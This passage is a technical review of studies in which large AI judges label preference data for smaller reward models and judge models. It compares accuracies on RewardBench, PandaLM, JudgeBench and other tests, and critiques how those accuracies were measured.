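In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which Google first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI labels could replace human ones. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, and their reward models were copies of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The judge labelled pairs from three datasets that already had human labels: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful chatbot replies, and harmless chatbot replies. For each pair, the team took the probability that the judge would answer "1" rather than "2", averaged it over both response orders, and trained the reward model on that soft label. They also trained reward models of the same size on the human labels.

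| Agreement with human labels | Judge (PaLM 2 Large) | Student on judge's labels | Student on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful replies | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The student scores below its judge in every row, but the two columns cover different test items. On summaries, the team scored the judge only on pairs where the human annotator had expressed high confidence, and the student on a holdout set of human preferences. Confident pairs are easier, so the judge would probably have scored below 78% on the student's test, and the true gap may be smaller than 3.8 points or may not exist.

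The dialogue tasks had no such filter. But the team chose the judge's prompt by its score on the same sample of about 4,000 pairs used to measure the judge's accuracy, which slightly inflates that accuracy. The students' test set was also small. If it was the validation split, which has about 1,300 pairs, the standard error of each gap is about 1.5 points, so neither the 1.3-point nor the 2.4-point gap is statistically significant.

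In two other runs on summaries, the student agreed with people more often than its judge did. When a shorter prompt asked PaLM 2 Large for a verdict without reasoning, the judge agreed with people 76.1% of the time and its student 77.9%. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the figures were 62.7% for the judge and 66.4% for the student. The judges were again tested on easier pairs than the students, so the difference between the tests can't explain the students' lead. The students plausibly averaged out their judges' random errors, but a test on identical items would be needed to settle it.

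The shorter prompt produced less accurate labels than the longer one (76.1% against 78.0%), but the reward model trained on them was more accurate (77.9% against 74.2%). Lee and colleagues don't explain why. The reason may be that a judge that answers immediately relies only on text the reward model also reads, while a judge that first writes an explanation relies partly on that explanation, which the reward model never sees.

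Sampling 16 explanations per pair and averaging the resulting preferences did not improve the judge either. Its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a low sampling temperature and to 72.8% at a high one. A developer who wants to compare a student with the judge at its best therefore can't assume that more samples make the judge stronger.

### More accurate rewards, but not better chatbots

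The accuracies in the table poorly predicted how useful the reward models were. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels was five points more accurate than the one trained on the judge's labels. But when Lee and colleagues used each to train a chatbot, human raters preferred the two chatbots' summaries equally often. On harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was also more accurate, but raters found only 76% of its chatbot's replies harmless, compared with 88% for the chatbot trained with the judge's labels.

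The student trained on the longer prompt's labels was 3.7 points less accurate than the student trained on the shorter prompt's labels. But raters preferred the summaries of the chatbot trained with the less accurate student 59% of the time (55% after a correction for length).

Lee and colleagues also trained a chatbot without a separate reward model. During reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 Extra-Small rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot with a reward model of the same size that had learned from PaLM 2 Extra-Small's pairwise labels. Raters preferred the first chatbot's summaries 60% to 40%, or 56% to 44% after correcting for length.

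The losing chatbot was trained with the student that scored 66.4% against its judge's 62.7%, so the student's higher accuracy on a fixed set of pairs did not produce a better chatbot. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training a student on the judge's preferences may lose some of the information in them. The student's training pairs also go out of date, because the chatbot's answers change during reinforcement learning until they no longer resemble the answers the student learned from. A prompted judge avoids this second problem because it wasn't trained on those pairs. The comparison doesn't separate the two reasons, and the two methods also differ in that the judge rated single answers while the student was trained on comparisons.

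### How RM-Distiller gets more out of the judge

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap between judge and student. They drew 10,000 instructions from a public preference dataset and had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer them. For each instruction, a prompt told the judge to score two of the answers from 1 to 10, without explanation. They ran the experiment once with GPT-4o as judge and once with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 3 billion parameters.

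A baseline reward model, trained only on which of two answers GPT-4o preferred and with the standard loss, averaged 70.3% over RewardBench's four sections, against 82.4% for GPT-4o itself. Before training, the same 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% as a prompted judge. Six published alternatives, which use the judge's scores, critiques or rewritten answers, scored between 64.2% and 75.4%.

RM-Distiller makes three changes to the plain recipe. One is to train the student on how much better the judge thought the winner was. If s is the judge's score and r the student's, the loss is:

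loss = ((r_marked − r_other) − (s_marked − s_other))²

Suppose the student gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.4, a lead of 0.8. If the judge scored them 6 and 5, the student's lead is about right and the loss is 0.04. If the judge scored them 8 and 5, the loss is 4.84, and training widens the student's lead. The usual loss is 0.37 in both cases, because it takes into account which one the judge preferred but not by how much.

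Another change is to have the judge make new pairs. The judge writes its own answer to the instruction, explains why the losing answer is worse, and then edits the losing answer as lightly as possible until it is as good as its own. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the instruction asks how to get the last element of a list L in Python. The losing answer gives L[0], and the judge changes only that, to L[-1]. The student then trains on the edited answer as the winner and the original as the loser.

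A judge that scores such a pair from scratch often gives the two nearly identical answers the same score. So the prompt includes the original answer's score and the judge's own critique, and asks for the edited answer's score on the same scale. With Qwen3-14B as judge, this raised the student's RewardBench average from 75.8% to 78.7%. The team kept only the new pairs in which the edit had raised the score by more than three points, and added them to the original pairs.

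The remaining change in RM-Distiller is that the student keeps its text output and uses part of its training to predict the judge's own answers word by word. An ordinary reward model loses its text output and trains only on scores, which can erode what the underlying language model knew. If the judge is an open model that shares the student's vocabulary, the student also learns to match the judge's probabilities for each next word.

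The three changes, added one after another, raised the student's RewardBench average from 70.3% to 72.7%, 76.8% and 79.5% with GPT-4o as judge, and from 71.8% to 75.7%, 78.7% and 80.2% with Qwen3-14B. The biggest gain with GPT-4o came with the edited pairs, but these also enlarged the training set, so some of that gain may come from having more data. Zhou and colleagues also compared settings by their RewardBench scores. With GPT-4o, weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the writing practice gave averages of 76.8%, 78.2%, 79.5% and 76.0%, and they report the best. The improved student would therefore probably score slightly below 79.5% on a fresh test.

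Even so, the improved student stayed below both judges, GPT-4o at 82.4% and Qwen3-14B at 83.9%. RewardBench's overall score gives the 456 hard chat pairs the same weight as the 1,431 reasoning pairs. Weighting each section by its number of pairs puts the student ahead of GPT-4o, at about 82.0% versus 80.1%.

### When the dataset already has labels

The improved student did pass its judge's average in a second version of the experiment, which kept the dataset's own answers and labels but dropped every pair on which the judge disagreed with the label. The student scored 83.6% with GPT-4o as the judge and 84.5% with Qwen3-14B, 1.2 and 0.6 points above the respective judges.

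These students did not learn from the judge alone, because every label also had to pass a check against another source. Their leads over the judges are also small. If student and judge disagree on 10% of the easy chat pairs and 40% of the hard ones, with the other sections in between, the standard error of the difference is about one point. On RM-Bench, the judges did better: GPT-4o scored 67.6% and Qwen3-14B scored 69.1%, while the students trained on the labels they filtered each scored about 66%.

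### Better on reasoning, much worse on hard chat

RewardBench's section scores show large differences in both directions. All the students in this table had GPT-4o as their judge.

| Accuracy on RewardBench | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96.1% | 70.7% | 87.8% | 75.1% | 82.4% |
| Student before training, prompted | 88.3% | 43.2% | 55.1% | 42.7% | 57.3% |
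| Plain student | 93.3% | 37.7% | 69.3% | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Improved student | 95.5% | 51.1% | 84.1% | 87.4% | 79.5% |
| Plain student, existing labels | 77.4% | 71.3% | 86.5% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| Improved student, existing labels | 92.7% | 64.3% | 90.7% | 86.9% | 83.6% |

The plain student beat GPT-4o on reasoning by 5.9 points, and the student trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts also beat its judge there, 83.5% to 82.0%. The kind of answers in the training pairs evidently mattered more than the accuracy of their labels. The student in the fifth row learned from labels that GPT-4o and the dataset agreed on, which should contain fewer mistakes, yet it scored 21 points lower on reasoning. Averaging out random errors is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the students beat their judges.

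Part of the lead may come from how Zhou and colleagues tested the judge. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), who built RewardBench, measured 84.9% for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same reasoning section, almost ten points more than Zhou and colleagues did. Only the improved student, at 87.4%, scored above 84.9%, while the plain student scored 81.0%.

A judge that gives whole-number scores without an explanation is at a disadvantage on the reasoning section. About two thirds of the pairs there are code, and often only a word or symbol separates the working program from the buggy one. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to give nearly identical answers the same score. A reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so it almost never ties, and it gets full credit for scoring the correct program even slightly higher. If GPT-4o's test score came from the labelling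 prompt, ties would have lowered it, and the reward model trained on its labels could gain those points without knowing more about programming.

### What tells the right mathematics answer from the wrong one

The 447 mathematics pairs have a different weakness. In each pair, a person wrote the right answer as a reference solution, and a version of GPT-4 trained for mathematics wrote the wrong one. A student could do well by recognising which answer looks human-written, without checking the reasoning. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain misleading cues of this kind.

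Their own results suggest that it does. A 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model was right on 95.1% of the mathematics pairs, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. On the code pairs, where such a cue can't help, the reward model scored between 49% and 68%, depending on the programming language, and GPT-4o scored between 94% and 98%.

An even smaller OpenAssistant reward model got only 4.3% of the mathematics pairs right, while random guessing would get about half right. The model must have responded to something that separates correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, and preferred the incorrect ones. Any student that happens to have the opposite preference would score above 95% without any mathematical ability.

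The reasoning score is the average of the mathematics and code results, so the plain student's 81.0% could come from similar accuracy on both or from, for example, 95% on mathematics and 67% on code.

RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, replaces the human-written solutions in its mathematics section with answers from language models. Each question has four answers, and Malik and colleagues verified by hand which one was correct. They list eight leading reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which scored between 61.7% and 77.6% on this section. Among prompted judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9%. None of the eight is known to have been trained on these judges' labels, so the comparison doesn't test whether a reward model can become more accurate than its own judge. But the large lead that small models had over a prompted judge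 on RewardBench's mathematics pairs is absent here.

The evidence that the improved student has real skill is stronger on reasoning. Like the code pairs, the edited pairs consist of two nearly identical answers, one of which contains a mistake. The judge is weak at telling such answers apart, but it doesn't need to here, because it made the correction itself and the label follows from that. With GPT-4o as judge, adding the edited pairs raised reasoning accuracy from 79.2% to 89.1%. But with Qwen3-14B, accuracy went from 86.0% to 85.4%, so the effect isn't dependable.

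### Hard chat pairs and the preference for style

The hard chat section consists mostly of pairs that researchers designed to mislead AI judges. Of its 456 pairs, 419 come from LLMBar, a test that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) assembled by hand in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. One hundred of the LLMBar pairs are ordinary ones with a clear winner. In the largest group of the remaining pairs, the correct answer is a weak model's response to the instruction, and the wrong answer is a stronger source's response to a similar but different instruction. The wrong answer therefore tends to be more polished.

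Zeng and colleagues then had ChatGPT judge each candidate pair eight times, using four prompts with the responses in both orders. They discarded the pairs that ChatGPT mostly judged correctly and checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of the final labels. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 82.8% with a prompt that gave it general rules and had it write its own criteria and reference answer first.

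The plain student had few training examples of what these pairs test. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same instruction, so the judge rarely had to reject a good-looking answer for being off the subject. The answers came from four chatbots of similar size, and the one with more detail and better presentation probably won most of the time, often deservedly. The labels therefore fit "prefer the answer that looks better" about as well as "prefer the answer that does what was asked", and the student could learn the first rule even if every label was correct.

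This is a different failure from inheriting the judge's systematic errors. Inheriting those errors can make a student less accurate than the judge, but it can at most double the error rate, because a student that has learned the judge's average verdict is wrong only on kinds of pair where the judge is wrong at least half the time. GPT-4o was wrong on 29.3% of the hard chat pairs, so a student limited only by GPT-4o's errors should be right on at least 41.4%. The plain student was right on 37.7%. With 456 pairs, the difference could be chance, but the student is still at or below the lowest accuracy that GPT-4o's errors alone could produce.

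RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, gives clearer evidence. When the right answer had the more attractive style, the plain student was right 91.9% of the time and GPT-4o 83.8%. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, the student fell to 13.6% and GPT-4o to 48.2%. A model that judged only style would score 100% and 0%, close to the student's scores. The student beat its judge by eight points on the first kind of pair only because it gave less weight to correctness.

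Other small models trained as evaluators show the same preference. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that open language models fine-tuned as judges scored below chance on LLMBar's misleading pairs, while GPT-4 remained fairly accurate on all of them. The study suggests that the fine-tuned models' high scores on data similar to their training set may come from relying on superficial cues.

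The student's size does not seem to be the obstacle. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same plain student on the dataset's existing pairs, it scored 71.3% on hard chat, slightly more than GPT-4o. However, its score on ordinary chat fell from 93.3% to 77.4%, and its reasoning score was also lower. One section of RewardBench 2 follows LLMBar's method of altering the instruction to get off-topic answers, but does not make the wrong answers more polished. On that section, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on other data, scored 96.0%, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

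The edited pairs, whose two answers are almost the same in style, were meant to break the link between style and quality, and they partly did. With GPT-4o as judge, adding them raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest pairs from 19.0% to 34.6% and lowered it on the easiest from 90.9% to 79.8%, as expected if the student relied less on style. Accuracy on hard chat rose only from 41.2% to 43.6%. Adding the writing practice then raised it to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve.

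The preference for longer answers was the hardest bias to remove. EvalBiasBench, a small test of known judge biases, includes pairs that test whether a model wrongly prefers the longer answer. GPT-4o was right on 44.1% of these pairs, the plain student on 5.9% and the improved student on 17.7%.

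## JudgeLM and Eurus-RM-7B: open models reported to beat GPT-4

The students in the two controlled studies mostly scored below their judges, but several open models are known for the opposite result. JudgeLM and Eurus-RM-7B each scored above GPT-4 on human-labelled tests, and RISE-Judge-32B scored above GPT-4o on RewardBench. JudgeLM trained only on GPT-4's verdicts, and its widest lead on a test with published labels disappears when the comparison uses a later version of GPT-4. The other two models also trained on known answers, which accounted for most of RISE-Judge's lead.

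### How JudgeLM was made

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, collected 105,000 instructions from public datasets and had 11 open language models answer them. For each instruction, they drew two answers at random and had GPT-4 score both from 1 to 10, then explain the scores. Each judgment cost about four cents. They used 100,000 of the judgments to train versions of the open chatbot Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and kept the other 5,000 for validation.

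JudgeLM is a student judge, not strictly a reward model. It reads both answers together and writes two scores as text, so it can declare a tie. It can also pick up GPT-4's bias towards answers in one position. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues added copies of training examples with the answers and their scores swapped. In a 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM trained on 3,500 judgments, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

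Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge every pair again with a reference answer in the prompt, which changed its scores on most pairs. JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 80.2% of the time when trained and tested with references, and 75.9% of the time when trained and tested without them. A model trained only with references did worse when tested without them, and vice versa, so they left the reference out of a random subset of the training examples.

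### What 90% agreement with GPT-4 measures

The best-known JudgeLM figure is 90.1%, the rate at which the largest model agreed with GPT-4 on the validation set. Zhu and colleagues compare it with 82%, the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. But the two figures come from different pairs of answers, and the first measures how well JudgeLM imitates GPT-4. Alone, the 90.1% figure shows only that the two models' accuracies are within ten points of each other.

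A student can agree more with its judge by learning the habits of one version of that judge, including its mistakes. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* ran the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test pairs and found that this version matched the older GPT-4's labels 84.2% of the time. The final 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM matched them more often, 89.0% of the time.

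### The PandaLM test and GPT-4's surplus of ties

The main evidence that JudgeLM is more accurate than GPT-4 comes from a test that Wang, Yu and colleagues built for their own student judge in *PandaLM* (2023). Three trained annotators compared pairs of answers from five open models of about 7 billion parameters each, and marked the better answer or a tie. Wang and colleagues discarded the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, keeping 999 of about 2,500.

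| Accuracy on the PandaLM test | Source of training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | – | 63.0% |
| GPT-4, as run by Wang and colleagues | – | 66.5% |
| PandaLM-7B | GPT-3.5 | 59.3% |
| PandaLM-70B | GPT-3.5 | 66.9% |
| JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 | 65.1% |
| JudgeLM-13B | GPT-4 | 69.0% |
| JudgeLM-33B | GPT-4 | 75.2% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | – | 75.8% |
| The same, reasoning before the verdict | – | 77.1% |

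JudgeLM-33B's 8.7-point lead over GPT-4 amounts to 87 pairs, too many to attribute to chance. However, Zhu and colleagues copied GPT-4's score from the PandaLM paper. They did not test their own teacher with the prompt that produced JudgeLM's training labels.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. By their counts, GPT-4 had 330 ties and the annotators had 105, so at least 225 of GPT-4's ties were wrong. That is two thirds of its 335 mistakes. On the 669 pairs where GPT-4 picked a winner, it was right at least 83.6% of the time. Even if all its other verdicts had been correct, the wrong ties would have kept it from scoring above 77.5%.

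*An Empirical Study* tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 75.8%, six pairs more than JudgeLM-33B, and 77.1% when it reasoned first. This version is newer than the GPT-4 that JudgeLM learned from, so the result doesn't show whether JudgeLM beat its teacher. The original comparison doesn't show this either, because the rule for conflicting verdicts could account for JudgeLM's whole lead. The students' scores also vary with the set-up. *An Empirical Study* measured 68.2% for JudgeLM-7B, three points more than Zhu and colleagues did.

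PandaLM is a cleaner example of a model outperforming the judge that labeled its training data, because Wang and colleagues tested both models under the same two-order rule. PandaLM-70B learned from 300,000 GPT-3.5 verdicts, after the team removed every pair on which GPT-3.5's verdict changed with the order. It beat GPT-3.5 by 3.9 points, or 39 pairs. The margin of error could be as large as five points, so even this lead may be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 3.7 points below GPT-3.5, so if the larger model's lead is real, its size probably helped.

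The PandaLM training labels came with GPT-3.5's explanation and a reference answer. When Wang and colleagues trained the small model on the verdicts alone, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 47.3%. Answering "2" every time would also score 47.3%, so it seems to have learned almost nothing from them.

A smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much the prompt can change a judge's accuracy. People graded a model's answers to questions about images as correct, partly correct or wrong. JudgeLM-33B matched their grades 91.7% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 86.7% of the time, but 95.6% when its prompt included seven worked examples.

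### One annotator as the truth

Zhu and colleagues also compared judges using one person's verdicts as the truth. JudgeLM-33B agreed with that person 90.7% of the time, GPT-4 84.5%, and a second annotator 79.8%. Zhu and colleagues don't report the sample size, but JudgeLM and GPT-4 disagree on only about 11% of validation pairs, so about 105 pairs would be enough to make the 6.2-point lead statistically significant.

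If the two models disagree that rarely, JudgeLM must have corrected at least 40% of GPT-4's mistakes and got wrong at most 3% of the pairs GPT-4 judged correctly. Averaging out random errors could explain some of this. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 14.2% of the validation pairs and JudgeLM-33B's on 8.6%. At least one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong, so order effects lowered GPT-4's accuracy by at least 7.1 points and JudgeLM's by at least 4.3. This 2.8-point difference would be a little under half of JudgeLM's lead. GPT-4 also scored the answers before giving any explanation, and apparently in only one order, so JudgeLM beat the weakest form of GPT-4 as a judge.

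The human labels treated as correct in this comparison are doubtful, though. If both annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate and agreed on 79.8% of pairs, each would be wrong about 11% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with the first annotator on only about 89%. JudgeLM scored higher than that. Either the second annotator was much less careful, or JudgeLM and the first annotator shared some tendencies unrelated to which answer is better.

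The way the team labelled the validation set makes shared tendencies more likely. The researchers judged the pairs themselves without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, then refined their labels after comparing them with GPT-4's. This may have moved the labels towards GPT-4's verdicts. If the models were scored against the refined labels, that would raise the measured accuracy of both GPT-4 and its student.

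### JudgeLM outside its training format

Almost half of the PandaLM test covers task types absent from JudgeLM's validation set, such as summarising and business writing. But both use the same format, with one instruction, two answers from small open models, and a verdict that can be a tie. *An Empirical Study* tested JudgeLM-7B on pairs that differ more from the validation set.

| Accuracy | JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4, November 2023 version |
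|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test pairs (GPT-4 labels) | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM test | 68.2% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J test, pairs with human labels | 45.3% | 56.9% |
| MT-Bench, two-turn conversations | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs with a clear winner | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| SALAD-Bench, safety | 82.5% | 98.8% |

The gap is under two points on JudgeLM's own pairs and 7.6 to 31.5 points on the others. JudgeLM-7B was wrong on more than a third of LLMBar's ordinary pairs, which are not designed to mislead a judge.

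Better prompting also did not improve JudgeLM. When asked to explain before giving its scores, it kept to its old format and scored 81.7% on its own test pairs. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered that to 68.6%. DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of JudgeLM-7B's size and cannot write text, scored 81.3% after training on the same labels. The study concludes that a fine-tuned judge has become a classifier for one task and cannot replace GPT-4 in general.

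That conclusion is well supported for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the study did not test the 33-billion-parameter model that produced the reported wins. It also found that JudgeLM-7B was right 79.8% of the time on the half of the PandaLM test where it was most confident. Using GPT-4 for only the other half gave 75.1% accuracy on the whole test at half the cost, close to the 75.8% from using GPT-4 throughout.

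*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) later tested JudgeLM at all three sizes on 350 pairs of answers covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, and comparing them with known answers or running the code showed that one was right and the other wrong. JudgeLM-7B, 13B and 33B scored 25.1%, 26.9% and 35.7%, and GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts.

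The scores are better than they look, because random guessing would score 25%, not 50%. Tan and colleagues run each judge with the answers in both orders and count contradictory verdicts, or two ties, as wrong. JudgeLM-33B therefore did somewhat better than guessing, and the two smaller models roughly matched it. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because the pairs consist of answers to questions that it sometimes gets wrong. JudgeLM was trained on answers from weak 2023 models, where one answer in a pair is often visibly broken, and this helps little when both answers are fluent.

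The same rule gives reward models an advantage. They give each response a single score regardless of order, so one that guessed at random would get 50%. Five reward models scored between 59% and 64% on JudgeBench, above GPT-4o, but part of that lead comes from the scoring rule.

### What went into Eurus-RM-7B

Eurus-RM-7B does score each response separately. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, started from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and first trained it to write solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems. They then added a scoring layer and trained it on about 800,000 pairs from three sources:

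- UltraFeedback supplied 340,000 pairs of chatbot answers with labels from GPT-4.
- UltraInteract, which the team built, supplied 460,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. The labels come from comparing each solution with a known answer or running it against test cases.
- UltraSafety supplied about 3,000 pairs on harmful requests.

GPT-4 also helped build UltraInteract by pointing out errors to the model writing the solutions, but it could see the correct answer and did not decide the labels. More than half of Eurus-RM-7B's training pairs therefore have gold labels, and the model was trained only partly on GPT-4's labels.

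Known answers also made a different loss possible. For UltraInteract pairs, Yuan and colleagues added two terms to the usual loss that depend on each score by itself:

loss = −ln σ(r_right − r_wrong) − ln σ(r_right) − ln σ(−r_wrong)

The added terms push the scores of correct solutions above zero and those of incorrect ones below it. Suppose the correct solution scores 1.2 and the incorrect one 0.4. The usual loss is 0.37, and the added terms contribute 0.26 for the correct solution and 0.91 for the incorrect one, whose score is on the wrong side of zero. If both scores drop by 0.8, to 0.4 and −0.4, the usual loss stays at 0.37 but the added terms fall from 1.18 to 1.03, so training favors the lower pair of scores. The method makes sense only when a response is right or wrong on its own. Yuan and colleagues kept the usual loss for the UltraFeedback pairs, where the labels indicate only which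 of two answers is better.

### Which part could carry the lead over GPT-4

Eurus-RM-7B agreed with human labels 64.5% of the time on the Auto-J test, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4. On MT-Bench the figures were 72.9% and 63.9%. Yuan and colleagues took most of the results for other models from earlier publications, so GPT-4 may not have been tested with its best prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 42.7% on Auto-J, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers, which suggests that prompted judges lost points there for ties or conflicting verdicts.

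The Auto-J lead is also narrow. If exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the pairs, a 2.6-point lead is statistically significant only with about 1,700 pairs or more. Eurus-RM-7B's biggest lead on Auto-J is in mathematics, 62.5% to 51.4%. Every published score in that column is a multiple of 1/72, so this part of the test probably has 72 pairs, which would make the lead eight pairs. The nine-point lead on MT-Bench is much harder to attribute to chance.

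To find out what each ingredient adds, Yuan and colleagues trained versions without it.

| Accuracy | RewardBench, reasoning | Auto-J | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | 61.9% | 63.9% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.0% | 64.5% | 72.9% |
| Without the added loss terms | 77.5% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| Without UltraSafety | 81.7% | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Without UltraSafety and UltraFeedback | 73.4% | 58.7% | 67.2% |
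| UltraRM-13B | 82.0% | 59.9% | 56.0% |

The added loss terms made no difference on the two human-labelled tests, so they can't explain the lead over GPT-4. They seem to add 9.5 points on RewardBench's reasoning section, but their true effect could be a good deal smaller. Removing 3,000 safety pairs lowered the score on the same section by 5.3 points, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs.

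UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels matter most on the human-labelled tests. With UltraSafety already removed from the training data, removing these labels too lowered Eurus-RM-7B's score by 7.0 points on Auto-J and 5.4 on MT-Bench. The model then fell below GPT-4 on Auto-J but still led it by 3.3 points on MT-Bench, even though it had learned almost nothing about chat preferences from GPT-4's verdicts.

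There are no results for a version of Eurus-RM-7B trained on UltraFeedback alone, which would settle the question. The nearest substitute is UltraRM-13B, an earlier reward model by the team that made UltraFeedback, which scored below GPT-4 on both tests. It differs from Eurus-RM-7B in more than its data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Most likely, Eurus-RM-7B learned much of what people prefer in chat from GPT-4's labels, and the checked solutions, together with the earlier training on solving problems, raised its scores above GPT-4's.

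The correct checked solutions came mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the incorrect ones from four open models, so a reward model could learn to recognise which model wrote a solution instead of whether it was correct. Another experiment suggests that Eurus-RM-7B learned more than that. Yuan and colleagues had a single model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer each problem 16 times and let the reward model pick an answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a random pick was right 8.5% of the time and the reward model's pick 17.3%. When the reward model was trained without UltraFeedback and UltraSafety, the figure was 17.4%, so the checked solutions were enough by themselves to produce the gain on MATH. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the reward model's pick was right 43.9% of the time, but 35.3% when it was trained without those two datasets.

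Eurus-RM-7B averaged 82.4% over RewardBench's four sections, the same average Zhou and colleagues later measured for GPT-4o as a prompted judge. Eurus-RM-7B scored higher on reasoning (87.0% to 75.1%) but lower on hard chat (65.3% to 70.7%) and safety (80.7% to 87.8%). Lambert and colleagues measured 84.9% for GPT-4o on the same reasoning pairs, which reduces Eurus-RM-7B's lead there to about two points. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 86.7%, more than four points above Eurus-RM-7B.

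### RISE-Judge and the items that GPT-4o got wrong

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used that August version as the judge in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. Their RISE-Judge-32B, built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, writes an analysis and then a verdict. It averaged 92.7% on RewardBench, six points above GPT-4o.

Yu and colleagues began with public datasets that already mark the better answer in each pair. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and if it chose the marked answer both times, its written judgment became a training example. The student first learned to reproduce about 20,000 examples, roughly a fifth of which were ordinary conversations without judging.

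The second stage used the pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong in at least one order. The student wrote six judgments of each pair, and the dataset's labels showed which ones reached the right verdict. Yu and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train the student to favor judgments with the right verdict over those with the wrong one. GPT-4o's verdicts were used only to select the pairs, and the dataset's labels alone determined which judgments the student was trained to favor.

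| Model | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no training as a judge | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with the first stage only | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the second stage only | 91.8% |
| RISE-Judge-32B, both stages | 92.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the developer's own chatbot version of the same model, matched GPT-4o without any training as a judge. Training on GPT-4o's judgments, after using gold labels to remove the wrong ones, gave a score only 0.7 points higher. The second stage added 4.8 points by itself and 5.0 points on top of the first stage. Nearly all of RISE-Judge's lead over GPT-4o therefore comes from gold labels on the pairs where GPT-4o failed. A developer who has only a judge's verdicts cannot repeat this, because finding those pairs requires another source of information.

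The size of the lead is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues tested three prompts on RewardBench, and the 92.7% comes from a detailed Chinese one, though they report that the choice of prompt made little difference. GPT-4o's score comes from the public leaderboard.

Half of the six-point lead comes from the reasoning section, where RISE-Judge scored 98.8% and GPT-4o 86.6%. RISE-Judge was trained partly on PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions from the same project as RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Tan and colleagues suspect that training on PRM800K explains why reward models score as high as 97% on that section and much lower on JudgeBench. Yu and colleagues checked that no training example appears in the test. They also made the correct solution equally likely to come from either of their two sources, so that its style would not reveal the answer. RISE-Judge may still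 have gained from training on the same kind of problem and solution.

RISE-Judge's labels also seem useful for training a chatbot. Yu and colleagues trained an internal model on pairs labelled by RISE-Judge and, separately, on pairs labelled by GPT-4o. On AlignBench, a Chinese chat test scored out of ten, the version trained on RISE-Judge's labels reached 7.60 and the version trained on GPT-4o's reached 7.40, both up from 7.20 before training. GPT-4o graded both versions, and the report gives no margin of error for the 0.2 difference.

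## Qwen's reward models for mathematical steps: judge labels checked against a second signal

RISE-Judge beat GPT-4o because its developers used existing labels to find the pairs GPT-4o had got wrong. The Qwen team at Alibaba applied a similar idea to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They checked a judge's verdicts against the problems' known answers. In 2025 the team released a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the checked labels. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. The judge, ten times larger, scored 61.2, and a student of the same size trained on the judge's verdicts alone scored 46.5. The published experiments do not isolate the effect of checking the labels, though it is the obvious explanation for the gain.

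### Two automatic ways to label a step

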